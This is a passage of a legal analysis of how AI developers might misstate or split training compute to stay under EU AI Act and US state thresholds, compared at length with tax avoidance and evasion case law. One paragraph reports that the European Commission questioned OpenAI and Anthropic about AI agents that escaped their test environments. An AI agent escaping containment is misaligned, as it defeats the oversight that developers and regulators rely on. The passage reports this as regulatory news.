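Failing to send a required notice breaches the Act, while a false reply to an information request is a separate ground for a fine. A company that sends no notice and later gives a false figure in reply to a request has therefore committed two infringements. It is slightly less clear which ground covers a false figure in a voluntary notice. The words "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" directly follow those about Article 91 requests, so a provider could argue that they cover only replies. This argument would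 barely help the provider, because a notice with a false figure does not contain the information that Article 52 requires.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Commission must also consider any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

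The European Commission has five years to impose a fine. Under its procedural regulation, if the breach is continuing, the five years start only on the day it ends. A developer that crossed the compute threshold in September 2026 and notified the Commission in September 2030 could face a fine until September 2035. The developer would argue that it committed the breach once, when the two-week notification period ended, and that the Commission's time to impose a fine ran out in 2031. The Commission has the better case, because the notice is meant to bring the model under supervision, and the model stays unsupervised for as long as the developer fails to notify. Even if the developer is right, a request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten.

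### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission called compliance dialogues, which are informal technical discussions with providers, its "first tool of choice", and said it may use formal powers where they are not sufficient. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

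The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. On 1 September it confirmed that it had written to more than thirty companies about safety and security and about copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two groups of recipients. One was the more than thirty companies, which had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. The other, which the Commission did not name, received the safety questions and reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models.

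Neither account mentions a question about training compute or a missing notice. The summaries are a natural place for the Commission to start, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. A missing compute notice is much harder to spot. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and an outsider who sees that a large model is absent may suspect that nobody notified the Commission about it. The outsider would still need an estimate of the model's compute.

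The next known step came in early November, when the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced this in Lisbon. She said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She mentioned formal investigations only as a possibility. The questions concern what the models did, so the companies can answer them without disputing a compute total. But her remarks show how much a regulator depends on companies' own reports, and compute totals are harder for journalists to discover than a cyberattack.

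Other people can report what the companies leave out. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* says the AI Office now has a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool. The office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert the Commission to a model that may carry systemic risk. Businesses that build on a model also have a right to complain about its provider. Employees are the most promising of these sources for a concealed training run, because customers and outside experts can test the finished model but can't see the training records.

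### What a developer can misreport in the United States

The American state laws give a developer fewer opportunities to state a false total. Their main duties, such as publishing a transparency report or reporting serious incidents, do not include telling the regulator how many operations the training took. If a developer hid its total from California, the visible result would be several missing documents, and the regulator would use the compute figure to prove that the developer owed them.

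California also forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that claims 9×10^25 operations for a model trained with 1.2×10^26 has misstated a quantity, which is not clearly a statement about catastrophic risk. The regulator would have a stronger case if the company had cited the figure as a reason the model could not cause a catastrophe. Either way, the regulator would first have to prove the true total, because the prohibition applies only to frontier developers and the company denies being one.

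It may be easier to prove what a company planned for a training run than how much compute the run used, and in California a budget for 1.2×10^26 operations can be enough evidence. The company cannot erase that evidence by splitting its later records.

The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in effect, so nobody can have missed a report under them in 2026. Once Illinois's yearly audits begin, an auditor might notice a model that a large developer had wrongly left out, but a company that denies being a frontier developer would not hire an auditor.

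The revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the federal reports in which a company could have given a false compute total.

### Six acts, from lawful to unlawful

The table applies the EU rules to six things a developer might do when its total is close to 10^25.

| Act | Standing under the AI Act | Fact that decides it | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model | Lawful | The extra operations never took place | Chip-use logs for the whole project |
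| Relying openly on a written exclusion | Lawful if the exclusion fits | The work is of the excluded kind | Configuration files for the run |
| Relying silently on a doubtful reading | Depends on the reading and on the company's care | What the company believed about the reading | Legal advice from before the deadline |
| Picking the low estimate | Unlawful if the best estimate is above the line | The company had a better estimate | Earlier versions of the calculation |
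| Omitting a known stage | Unlawful if the full total is above the line | The company knew that the stage took place and counted | Job records, compared with the estimate |
| Dividing accounts and records to conceal one run | Evasion if the run is above the line | The company divided them in order to conceal | A single training plan that covers all the accounts |

A company that trains a smaller model to avoid the law can say so openly. It has no duty to notify or to explain its choice.

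Relying on a written exclusion is just as safe if the facts meet its terms. A company that leaves out the compute used to train a distillation teacher must be able to show that the student learned only from the teacher's outputs and did not start from the teacher's weights. The configuration files would show where the starting weights came from. The company relies on the exclusion openly if it names the exclusion in the estimate and gives the Commission the same explanation when asked. It does not have to announce a total below the threshold.

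The hardest case is a developer that relies on a doubtful reading of the guidelines. The developer that trained six specialists and merged four stays below the threshold only if it may leave out the compute used to train the two it rejected. The wording of the guidelines favours that reading, so the developer can adopt it in good faith. If a court later disagrees, a dated note of the developer's reasons would be good evidence of care. But if the developer's lawyers advised that the reading would probably fail and it still did not report, it believed it had a duty and chose not to perform it, which is evasion if the duty existed.

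A company advised that its reading has an even chance of being right falls between these cases. It is not lying, but its silence is hard to defend as careful, because it could have asked the European Commission, which encourages informal contact during training. It could also have sent a notice that gave both totals and explained the difference. The company may have stayed silent to avoid an answer it didn't want, but a Commission official would probably not accept that as an excuse.

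A company acts unlawfully if it uses a low estimate in place of a better one that is above the threshold. If its best estimate is 9.5×10^24 and it records 9.0×10^24, it has not evaded the duty to notify, because neither figure requires a notice. But it would still be supplying misleading information if it gave the Commission the lower figure as its best estimate.

When an estimate omits a training stage, it matters whether the team that prepared it knew about the stage. The team may never have heard about a late round of reinforcement learning in another department. In that case, if the full total is above the threshold, the company has missed a notice and was probably negligent, since it was supposed to monitor compute throughout the model's life. If the team knew about the stage and left it out to stay below the threshold, the omission is intentional. The estimate is the same in both cases,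 so the Commission would have to look at who received the job records and when.

Separate accounts prove little by themselves, because companies also separate them for billing and security. They become part of an evasion when the company uses them to make one run look like several unrelated ones and the combined compute is above the threshold. If the combined compute is below the threshold, the company didn't have to send a notice, however secretive it was, but it could still be fined for a false answer about the accounts.

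### Showing what the company knew

An internal message such as "keep this model under 10^25" is weaker evidence of evasion than it looks, because the writer could be telling colleagues either to stop training early or to leave a stage out of the estimate. The message shows that the company knew about the threshold and wanted to stay below it, which is lawful. To prove evasion, the Commission also needs evidence that the company knew its total had exceeded the threshold or would exceed it.

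The most useful evidence of this comes from documents that the company wrote for other purposes. A team requesting chips has to state how many it needs and for how long, and the finance department wants a realistic figure. If the team budgeted for enough computing time to reach 1.1×10^25 FLOP, but the company estimated 9.0×10^24 in its compliance file for the same run, the company has to explain the difference. It may have a good explanation, such as cancelling the last week of training, which the chip-use logs would confirm or refute.

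The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code for an evaluation. It can determine the number of parameters from the weights, but not the number of training tokens, which the formula C ≈ 6 · P · D also requires. A dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 16.7 trillion tokens. If the provider trained it on 18 trillion tokens but reported 15 trillion, the reported total would be 9.0×10^24 FLOP, and the Commission would need the training records to show that the token count was false.

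Once the Commission has those records, it does not have to prove intent to impose a fine, since negligence is enough. Proof of intent would still affect the amount, because deliberate concealment is a more serious infringement than failing to pass job records between departments.

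## How does tax law tell avoidance from evasion, and when does it look past form?

In tax law too, an open arrangement can fail and leave the taxpayer owing the full tax, but the taxpayer commits evasion only by deceit or by deliberately breaching a known duty. American and British courts have accepted this distinction since at least the 1930s, but have agreed less on how far a judge may look past the legal form of an honest arrangement.

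### The Duke's gardener

The leading British case on the freedom to plan one's taxes is *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster*, which the House of Lords decided in 1935 but lawyers usually date to 1936, when it appeared in the law reports. In calculating his surtax, an extra tax on large incomes, the Duke could deduct annual payments he owed under a deed but not his servants' wages. In 1930 he began signing deeds that promised his servants weekly sums in recognition of their past service. His gardener, Frank Allman, was to receive 38 shillings a week for seven years, or until either man died, whether or not he stayed in the Duke's service.

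The Duke's solicitors also wrote to Allman that he could still claim full wages for future work, but that they expected him to be content with enough wages to bring his total up to his old pay. Lord Atkin supposed, for illustration, that the old wage was 60 shillings. On that figure, the Duke paid 38 shillings under the deed and 22 as wages, and deducted the 38 for tax.

The tax commissioners decided that the payments were wages in substance, but the House of Lords disagreed by four to one. Lord Tomlin said that everyone is entitled to arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and that the substance of a transaction lies in the legal rights it creates. Allman could have left his job the next day and still collected his 38 shillings a week, so the deed gave him a right that wages would not have. Lord Macmillan doubted that many employers would take such a risk. Lord Tomlin made an exception for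 what lawyers call a sham, a document that the parties never intend to act on and use only to conceal a different transaction.

Lord Atkin, who dissented, also accepted that the Duke could plan to pay less tax. But he read the solicitors' letter as a contract in which Allman agreed to take the deed money as part of his wages. Another employee, Detmar Blow, had a deed for £2,000 a year but no such letter, and Lord Atkin agreed with the other judges that the Duke could deduct his payments to Blow.

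### Why Mrs Gregory's plan failed

Four months earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had recognised the same freedom in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) but still ruled against the taxpayer. Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. If United Mortgage had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend. But the law let shareholders receive shares in a new company without immediate tax as part of a "reorganization". It defined that term to include a transfer of assets to a company controlled by the same shareholders.

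Mrs Gregory set up the Averill Corporation on 18 September 1928. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, received the Monitor shares and immediately sold them for $133,333.33. She deducted $57,325.45 as their cost and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue taxed her as if United Mortgage had paid her a dividend of the whole sale price.

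The Board of Tax Appeals accepted the plan because it matched the statutory definition word for word. The companies and transfers were real, and the Board thought that such a detailed statute left little room for inference. The case was appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), Judge Learned Hand agreed that a wish to avoid tax does not disqualify a transaction from a tax exemption, and added that nobody has even a patriotic duty to pay more tax. But he thought that a sentence can mean more than its separate words. Congress had created the exemption so that businesses could rearrange their holdings for business reasons, and Averill had done no business and was never going to do any.

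Unlike the Commissioner, Hand accepted that the steps had taken place, since Averill had existed and the shares had changed hands. But he thought they were not what Congress meant by a reorganisation. The Supreme Court upheld his decision, asking whether what Mrs Gregory did, apart from her tax motive, was what the statute intended. Her motive was therefore not why she lost, and a company that divided itself for business reasons could have had the tax treatment she sought, even if its owner welcomed the saving.

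When the Supreme Court called the reorganisation a disguise, it meant the legal form Mrs Gregory chose, and it mentioned no false entry or hidden document. She had reported the sale and calculated her tax on the basis that the plan worked. The courts rejected the plan, so she owed more tax. The case was civil, and neither court suggested that she had committed a crime.

### What makes evasion a crime

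Under 26 U.S.C. § 7201, anyone who wilfully attempts "in any manner to evade or defeat any tax" commits a felony. Wilfully failing to file a return is only a misdemeanour under § 7203. The U.S. Supreme Court drew the line between the two offences in *Spies v. United States* (1943), under earlier versions of these provisions. Spies admitted that he had earned enough to owe tax and had neither filed a return nor paid. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him of the felony on that basis alone. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because an "attempt" requires some positive act as well as the omissions.

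The Court gave examples of such acts, including keeping two sets of books, making false entries, destroying records and hiding assets. Even handling one's affairs to avoid making the usual records can be enough. The government had evidence that Spies insisted on receiving some income in cash, sent it to the bank by armoured car and deposited it in relatives' names. The Court left his motive to a jury, but said an act can support the charge even if it also served another purpose, such as hiding a different crime.

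The Justice Department's guidance to prosecutors likewise requires affirmative conduct meant to mislead the tax authority or to conceal assets or a tax liability. The § 7201 felony is therefore narrower than the everyday meaning of evasion, which includes keeping quiet about a tax one knows is due. Wilful silence without such conduct is still a crime, but a lesser one. Where § 7201 is a poor fit, the Department tells prosecutors to consider other charges, such as filing a false return or conspiring to defraud the United States.

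Both offences require wilfulness, which the U.S. Supreme Court defined in *Cheek v. United States* (1991) as the voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing proper returns after his return for 1979. By mid-1980 he was claiming 60 withholding allowances, which reduce the tax an employer takes from wages. He had attended seminars run by opponents of the income tax and testified that he sincerely believed he owed nothing. The trial judge told the jury that an honest belief was no defence unless it was also reasonable.

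The Supreme Court set the conviction aside. If Cheek truly thought that the tax code did not treat wages as income, he did not know of his duty, however unreasonable his belief. This defence is limited because a jury can refuse to believe the defendant. The jury could take into account that courts had told Cheek in several civil cases that his arguments were frivolous. His belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional was no defence, since a person who rejects a duty on that ground must know that the statute imposes it. A second jury convicted Cheek at his retrial.

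Most errors never reach a criminal court. The Supreme Court said in *Spies* that the law's purpose is not to punish honest differences of opinion or innocent mistakes made despite reasonable care. A taxpayer who makes such an error pays the missing tax with interest. Negligence adds a penalty, fraud adds a much larger one, and prosecution is reserved for wilful conduct.

Suppose Lee and Marsh both copy Mrs Gregory's plan. Lee reports the real dates and argues that the plan works. Marsh's lawyer warns him that it will fail because his new company lasted only six days, so Marsh backdates the company's papers by two years. Both men owe tax on a dividend, but only Marsh has committed evasion. Lee would also commit evasion if he lost in court and repeated the plan the next year without reporting the dividend, because by then he would know his legal duty.

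### Three tests for joining steps

In *Gregory*, the result depended on the meaning of one statutory word. In other cases, the parties agree on what the statute means but dispute how many transactions took place. Under the step-transaction doctrine, American courts treat formally separate steps as one transaction if the steps belong together, then apply the statute to the combined result. Courts use three tests to decide whether steps belong together, and the tests can give different answers.

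Under the binding-commitment test, a court joins two steps only if the parties were legally bound to take the second when they took the first. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone had moved part of its business into a new company and wanted to pass that company to its shareholders. It offered them about 57 per cent of the new company's shares in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The shareholders would have escaped immediate tax if Pacific had distributed at least 80 per cent, so they argued that the 1961 offer was the first step of a single distribution. The Court rejected this because Pacific had not been bound in 1961 to distribute the remainder.

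Under the mutual-interdependence test, a court asks whether the earlier step would have been pointless without the later one, whether or not a contract required the later step. In *American Bantam Car Co. v. Commissioner* (1948), the founders of a car company exchanged assets for its shares, and later gave some of those shares to underwriters as a reward for selling other shares to the public. The Tax Court held that the founders controlled the company immediately after the exchange, because the exchange made sense even if the underwriters never earned their reward.

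Under the end-result test, the broadest of the three, a court joins steps that the parties intended from the start as parts of a single plan. In *King Enterprises v. United States* (1969), the juice company Minute Maid bought all the shares of Tenco, a coffee company, for cash, notes and its own shares. Some months later it merged Tenco into itself. King Enterprises, one of the sellers, wanted the court to treat the sale and merger as one reorganisation because this would make much of its cash a lightly taxed dividend. Minute Maid had no binding commitment to merge when it bought the shares, but the Court of Claims found that the merger was the intended result and joined the steps.

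A court can also treat steps as separate because of what the parties intended, as the Tax Court did in *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987). The Penrod brothers exchanged their restaurant companies for McDonald's shares and sold nearly all of the shares within a year. The government argued that they had planned from the start to sell, which would have made the exchange taxable. The court considered all three tests and ruled for the brothers because it found that they had not intended to sell when they made the exchange.

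In *Gordon* and *King Enterprises*, it was the taxpayers who asked the court to join the steps. The step transaction doctrine is therefore a way of working out what happened, and a court that applies it is not accusing anyone of avoidance.

### One share sale under all three tests

Suppose Anna owns a building that cost her $200,000 and is now worth $1 million. American law lets her exchange it for shares in a company and defer the tax if she holds at least 80 per cent of the company immediately afterwards. She transfers the building to a new company for all 1,000 of its shares. Two months later she sells 400 of the shares to Ben for $400,000.

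If the steps are separate, Anna held 100 per cent after the exchange and owes no tax on it. Her shares take on the building's original cost, so the 400 she sold cost $80,000 and her taxable gain is $320,000. If the steps are one transaction, she ended up with only 60 per cent, so the exchange is taxable and her gain is the full $800,000.

| Facts when Anna forms the company | Binding commitment | Mutual interdependence | End result |
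|---|---|---|---|
| She plans to sell to Ben but has signed nothing, and would want the company anyway | Separate | Separate | One transaction |
| She plans to sell to Ben but has signed nothing, and the company is useless to her without the sale | Separate | One transaction | One transaction |
| She has signed a contract with Ben, but would want the company anyway | One transaction | Separate | One transaction |
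| She has no thought of selling until Ben approaches her a month later | Separate | Separate | Separate |

In the first three rows, $480,000 of taxable gain depends on which test the court chooses, and no fixed rule settles that choice. The binding-commitment test is the most predictable but the easiest to defeat, because Anna can agree on everything with Ben before the exchange and sign afterward. Courts have mostly confined it to steps years apart, as in *Gordon*. Under the end-result test, delaying the signature would not help her, but the court has to determine what she intended, and she has a reason to deny that she planned the sale.

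The step-transaction doctrine also overlaps with another American doctrine, economic substance. Sancilio (2016) compared the statutory definition of economic substance with the different step-transaction tests and found the results inconsistent. He traced the inconsistency to the unclear relationship between the doctrines, and proposed that courts apply economic substance first and keep the step-transaction doctrine as a backstop.

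### Economic substance

The economic-substance doctrine lets a court disregard a transaction that complies with the tax code but does nothing meaningful apart from saving tax. In *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, Preng, Webber and Vasquez trace the doctrine to *Gregory*. Judges developed it, and Congress wrote it into the tax code as § 7701(o) in the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*.

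A transaction now has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it. Before 2010, some courts accepted either condition alone. Rosenberg (2019), in *Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, concludes that the two conditions now have equal standing.

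A taxpayer can point to an expected profit, but the pre-tax profit must be substantial relative to the tax benefit. Suppose a company makes a series of trades, expecting them to earn $20,000 before tax and save $5 million in tax. The trades change its financial position a little, but the profit is only 0.4 per cent of the tax saving, so a court is unlikely to consider it substantial.

A multi-step plan by the telecommunications group LGI failed the test. According to Tax Controversy 360's *Section 7701(o)*, LGI conceded that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position. That should have been enough to defeat the plan, since a transaction must meet both conditions, but the court also considered LGI's purpose. LGI argued that the steps furthered compliance with Belgian company law. The court answered that LGI had not shown how, and that a step can further an aim without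 having that aim as a substantial purpose. Even a real benefit from one step would not have given the whole plan a purpose other than tax.

The result may therefore depend on which steps the court tests together. Suppose a company takes out a loan it needs for a new factory and adds a circular payment that only creates a deduction. The loan and the payment together have a business purpose, but the payment alone has none. Rosenberg argues that the 2010 statute left courts and the tax authority as free as before to decide what counts as the transaction.

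Congress also left open when the doctrine applies. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, points out that the statute covers transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant", and requires courts to decide relevance as if the statute had never been passed. Courts therefore have to rely on older cases, in which judges generally left alone ordinary choices such as whether to finance a company with loans or shares.

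A taxpayer who loses under § 7701(o) must pay a penalty as well as the tax. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of accuracy-related penalty on underpayments* sets the usual penalty at 20 per cent of the underpaid tax. PolicyRisk, which summarises the code, puts the rate at 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. On an underpayment of $1 million, the penalty is $200,000 with disclosure of the relevant facts and $400,000 without it.

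The taxpayer owes this penalty even if it had good reasons to think the plan would work. *Codified Economic Substance*, by the accounting firm Crowe, describes the 40 per cent rate as strict liability. Until 2022, Internal Revenue Service officials needed an executive's approval to raise the statutory doctrine, and Crowe reports that they seem to have used it more often since. The penalty is still civil, and to convict the same taxpayer of evasion, prosecutors would also have to prove an affirmative act and wilfulness.

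### From *Ramsay* to *Barclays Mercantile*

British courts moved away from the strictest reading of *Westminster* in *W. T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1982). Ramsay, a farming company, had made a taxable gain on land and bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. It acquired shares in another company and made it two loans, both at 11 per cent. It then used a right in the loan terms to raise one rate to 22 per cent and cut the other to zero. The loan at 22 per cent rose in value, and Ramsay sold it for a profit that it claimed was tax-free. Ramsay's shares in the borrowing company fell by about the same amount, and it claimed that fall as a loss.

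Apart from fees, the scheme left Ramsay no richer or poorer. The House of Lords looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss. Lord Wilberforce accepted that a court must respect genuine documents, as *Westminster* required, but said it need not look at each one in isolation when the parties meant them to operate together.

*Furniss v Dawson* (1984) applied this approach to a step with lasting effects. A family had agreed to sell its shares to a buyer. To postpone tax, it first transferred them to a company in the Isle of Man, which then sold them to the buyer. Unlike Averill, the company survived and kept the money. The House of Lords still taxed the family as if it had sold the shares directly, because the steps followed a plan fixed in advance and the transfer had no business purpose.

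In *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance v Mawson* (2004), the House of Lords rejected an earlier reading of these cases as a special rule that let judges strike out any step without a business purpose. A finance company in the Barclays group had bought a gas pipeline from the Irish state gas company for about £91 million, leased it back, and claimed the tax allowance for buying equipment. The tax authority objected that the purchase money had gone round in a circle through other companies, so that the seller could not freely use it. The finance company won because it had spent money on equipment for its leasing business, which was what the allowance required. What the seller did with the money made no difference.

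A British judge therefore first works out what the statute is meant to cover, then takes a realistic view of the facts to see whether they fit. The courts rejected Ramsay's claimed loss because Parliament had meant a real, commercial loss, but they upheld the pipeline allowance because Parliament had granted it for a purchase, and the purchase had really taken place.

On the same day, the House of Lords decided a case brought by the insurer Scottish Provident. The designers of the scheme in that case had deliberately left a small chance that it would not run as planned, hoping this would stop a court from treating the steps as one. The judges ignored the risk because the parties had included it only for that purpose and had expected the plan to go through.

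### Double reasonableness

EU law has a general principle against abuse of law, and Britain enacted its own general anti-abuse rule for tax in the Finance Act 2013. The rule covers abusive arrangements for which obtaining a tax advantage was the main purpose or one of the main purposes. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions involved.

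The word "reasonable" appears twice in this test so that the result does not depend on the judge's own view of tax planning. Under the Act, the judge must decide whether anyone could reasonably hold the view that the taxpayer's plan was reasonable. If a judge thinks that a plan goes too far but accepts that many sensible tax advisers would defend it, the plan is not abusive, and the tax authority has to rely on the ordinary law.

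A court considers whether the result of an arrangement fits the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the arrangement has contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it exploits a shortcoming in the law. The tax authority must prove that the arrangement is abusive. It must also consult an independent panel before it uses the rule, and the court must take the panel's opinion into account. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, found that a scheme that used gold bullion to reward employees was not a reasonable course of action.

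A taxpayer who loses under the rule has not necessarily committed a crime. The tax authority cancels the advantage by making a "just and reasonable" adjustment, and since 2016 it can add a penalty of 60 per cent. Like the American penalty for lack of economic substance, this penalty can apply to a taxpayer who told no lies, so misjudging the boundary of lawful planning can be expensive.

### Do these doctrines make the law too uncertain?

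The main objection to looking past form is that people should be able to read a tax statute and know what they owe. In *Westminster*, Lord Tomlin warned that taxing "the substance" would replace the law with "the incertain and crooked cord of discretion". Lord Russell added that the state may tax people only by the plain words of a statute, not by analogy. On this view, a judge who denies a benefit that the words allow has amended the statute, which is Parliament's job, and the taxpayer learns of the change only after acting.

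Many American practitioners share this complaint. Hollingworth (2010), in *The "Codified" Economic Substance Doctrine*, wrote that no judicial doctrine causes more uncertainty in tax, and reported that a panel of tax lawyers did not welcome the new statute. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* acknowledges that taxpayers generally rely on the code's detailed rules when planning, and that such doctrines can seem at odds with a rule-based system.

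Defenders reply that if rules are purely literal, advisers can change a step and sell a new scheme each time a legislature blocks the old one. Blocking schemes one at a time can also hurt people who were not avoiding anything. In 1934, while Mrs Gregory's case was still in the courts, Congress repealed the provision she had used. Companies that wanted to divide for genuine business reasons also lost the exemption, and Congress did not restore it until 1951, with conditions. Hand's reading of "reorganization" would have stopped her plan without affecting theirs. Legislatures can also write narrower rules, such as those against splitting a business to stay under a tax threshold, but they must first foresee the form the avoidance will take.

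The complaint that courts rewrite statutes is weakest when a judge is interpreting a particular word. Hand took the condition he applied to Mrs Gregory from the purpose of the exemption she claimed, rather than inventing it, and the finance company in *Barclays Mercantile* won when the court used the same method. The complaint is stronger against the step-transaction tests, because no statute specifies which one a court should use, and Anna's tax bill can depend on the choice even if she never thought about tax.

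Both countries limit the penalties that taxpayers risk when the law is uncertain, but neither removes them entirely. A taxpayer does not face prison for an honest mistake about the law, and the British rule protects a plan that informed people could reasonably defend. An American company whose plan lacks economic substance has less protection. Even if it takes careful advice and discloses everything, it can still owe the 20 per cent penalty because a court defined the transaction differently from the company.

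## How would tax law's tests sort a divided training run?

Courts would not need tax law's tests for most divided training runs, because the AI laws already add the parts together. Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, for example, a developer's own stages count together regardless of why it paused between them, so a court would have no reason to also ask whether they formed one transaction.

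The tests could matter where the rules don't count some of the compute that helped to make a model, such as the compute used to train a distillation teacher. They could also help where the total is above the threshold but nobody has to report it, as when an independent company continues training another company's model and stays below the one-third line.

Legal scholars have written little about how anti-avoidance ideas apply to compute thresholds. The closest work is *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), which uses the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of the AI Act, goes against its intent and makes economic sense for the company. Its examples of "FLOP-gaming" include distilling a large model into one below the threshold and choosing a small model that performs as well as a bigger one. The paper aims to show lawmakers where the Act is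 weak, so it does not address which of these arrangements a court should disregard.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for counting compute, as do Pistillo and Villalobos, but neither work uses the tax tests. The results below are therefore inferences from the tax cases and the AI laws. No court or regulator has endorsed them, and they assume that a court would have the power to apply such tests.

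### Five cases

The figures are for the EU threshold of 10^25 and can be multiplied by ten for the American states.

- Sale and return: company A trains a model with 9.0×10^24 FLOP and sells it to company B, which is independent on paper. Their contract requires B to train the model with another 2.9×10^24 and return it to A, which releases it. The model has received 1.19×10^25.
- Discarded teacher: a developer trains a teacher with 9.0×10^24 FLOP, uses it to train a student from random weights, and deletes it. Writing the student's data and training the student take 5.0×10^24 together, so the whole project takes 1.4×10^25.
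- Brief publication: a developer spends 2.0×10^24 FLOP on writing synthetic data, posts the data online for a week, withdraws it, and uses another 8.5×10^24 to train a model on it. The total is 1.05×10^25 if the cost of the data counts.
- Later decision: a developer trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and releases it. Five months later, small experiments with a new method go well, and the developer trains the model for another 6×10^24.
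- Smaller model: a developer plans a run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP and cuts it to 9.5×10^24 because of the threshold.

In the table, "joined" means a court would treat the steps as one transaction. Under economic substance, "fails" means a court would ignore the step. The last column gives the total that the EU rules best support once a court has settled the facts.

| Case | Binding commitment | Mutual interdependence | End result | Economic substance | EU total |
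|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale and return | Joined | Joined | Joined | The sale fails | 1.19×10^25 |
| Discarded teacher | Separate | Joined | Joined | Usually stands | 5.0×10^24 |
| Brief publication | Separate | Joined | Joined | The publication fails | 1.05×10^25 |
| Later decision | Separate | Separate | Separate | Stands | 1.4×10^25 |
| Smaller model | No steps to join | No steps to join | No steps to join | Stands | 9.5×10^24 |

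The tests' results do not always match the compute total. In the case of the discarded teacher, a court could join the steps and still leave the teacher's compute out of the total. In the case of the later decision, every test separates the stages, but the total is still above the threshold.

### The sale and return

All four tests go against A, but the EU rules lead to the same result without them. B has promised to train the model for A and return it, so B is working on A's behalf and its compute is part of the lifecycle of A's model.

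The tests would matter most in California. At ten times the scale, A uses 9.0×10^25 operations and B uses 2.9×10^25, and on the natural reading of SB 53 neither is a frontier developer. If a court combined the steps, it could treat A as having used all 1.19×10^26 operations. New York's regulator would need this argument less, because it could call A and B a group acting in concert.

The tests start to give different results if A changes the contract so that B has no duty to return the model and A has only an option to buy it back. Neither company is then bound to complete the plan, so the binding-commitment test separates the steps. It would also separate them if A and B had only discussed a return, since Wood LLP, a tax law firm, notes that negotiations alone have often not been enough. The interdependence test still joins the steps if B has no use for the model, because the sale would then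 be pointless without the return. The end-result test joins them if both companies intended the return from the start.

Economic substance depends more on who bears the risk. If B receives a fixed fee and gets its purchase price back, it cannot gain or lose from owning the model. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Uniformity Committee Economic Substance Report* (2018) describes an Oregon case about a property deal that produced early interest deductions without a matching economic risk. The court held that the deal would fail every federal version of the test.

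A court that applied this reasoning would ignore the sale but not the training, which B actually carried out for A. The sale would have substance if B offered the model to its own customers for a year and bore the loss if they did not want it.

### The discarded teacher

The binding-commitment test separates the teacher from the student because a company cannot make a contract with itself. It would join them only if the developer had promised the finished student to someone else, such as a customer. Since one company often carries out every stage of a divided run, the test would miss many of the arrangements that worry regulators. The Tax Adviser reports that tax courts have seldom applied it, and California Tax Lawyer (2002) says that most of them have considered it far too rigid.

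The interdependence test joins the steps because the developer had no use for the teacher except to make the student. If the developer had sold access to the teacher for several months, training the teacher would have made sense by itself and the test would separate the steps. The end-result test would still join them if the developer had planned the distillation from the start.

The arrangement usually passes the economic substance test. A student with a quarter of the teacher's parameters needs about a quarter of the computation for each token it generates, so the developer saves money every time someone uses it. If the student is as large as the teacher, the developer has paid for a second training run without getting a model that is cheaper to run, and would need another reason for it, such as better results from training on selected outputs.

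Even a court that treated the steps as one would not have to count the teacher's compute. The combined steps would still be distillation, and the Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher even when teacher and student are the same model. This exclusion appears only in the Commission's guidelines, so the Court of Justice could reject it as a misreading of "cumulative". That ruling would interpret the AI Act, however, and would not require the court to look past the form the developer chose.

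Pistillo and Villalobos describe a bolder version, in which the developer trains a teacher above the threshold but never launches it. They call such a teacher an "incognito" model. If the teacher took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, the student's total would not change, but the developer might have separate duties for the teacher. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. A regulator could argue that generating the student's training data is such a process.

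Under the American state laws, training a teacher model ten times larger would make the company a frontier developer as soon as training began, because the definition does not depend on release. The student model would still not be a frontier model, so the company would not have to produce a transparency report for it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose closing this gap by regulating any student model whose teacher is above the threshold.

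### The brief publication

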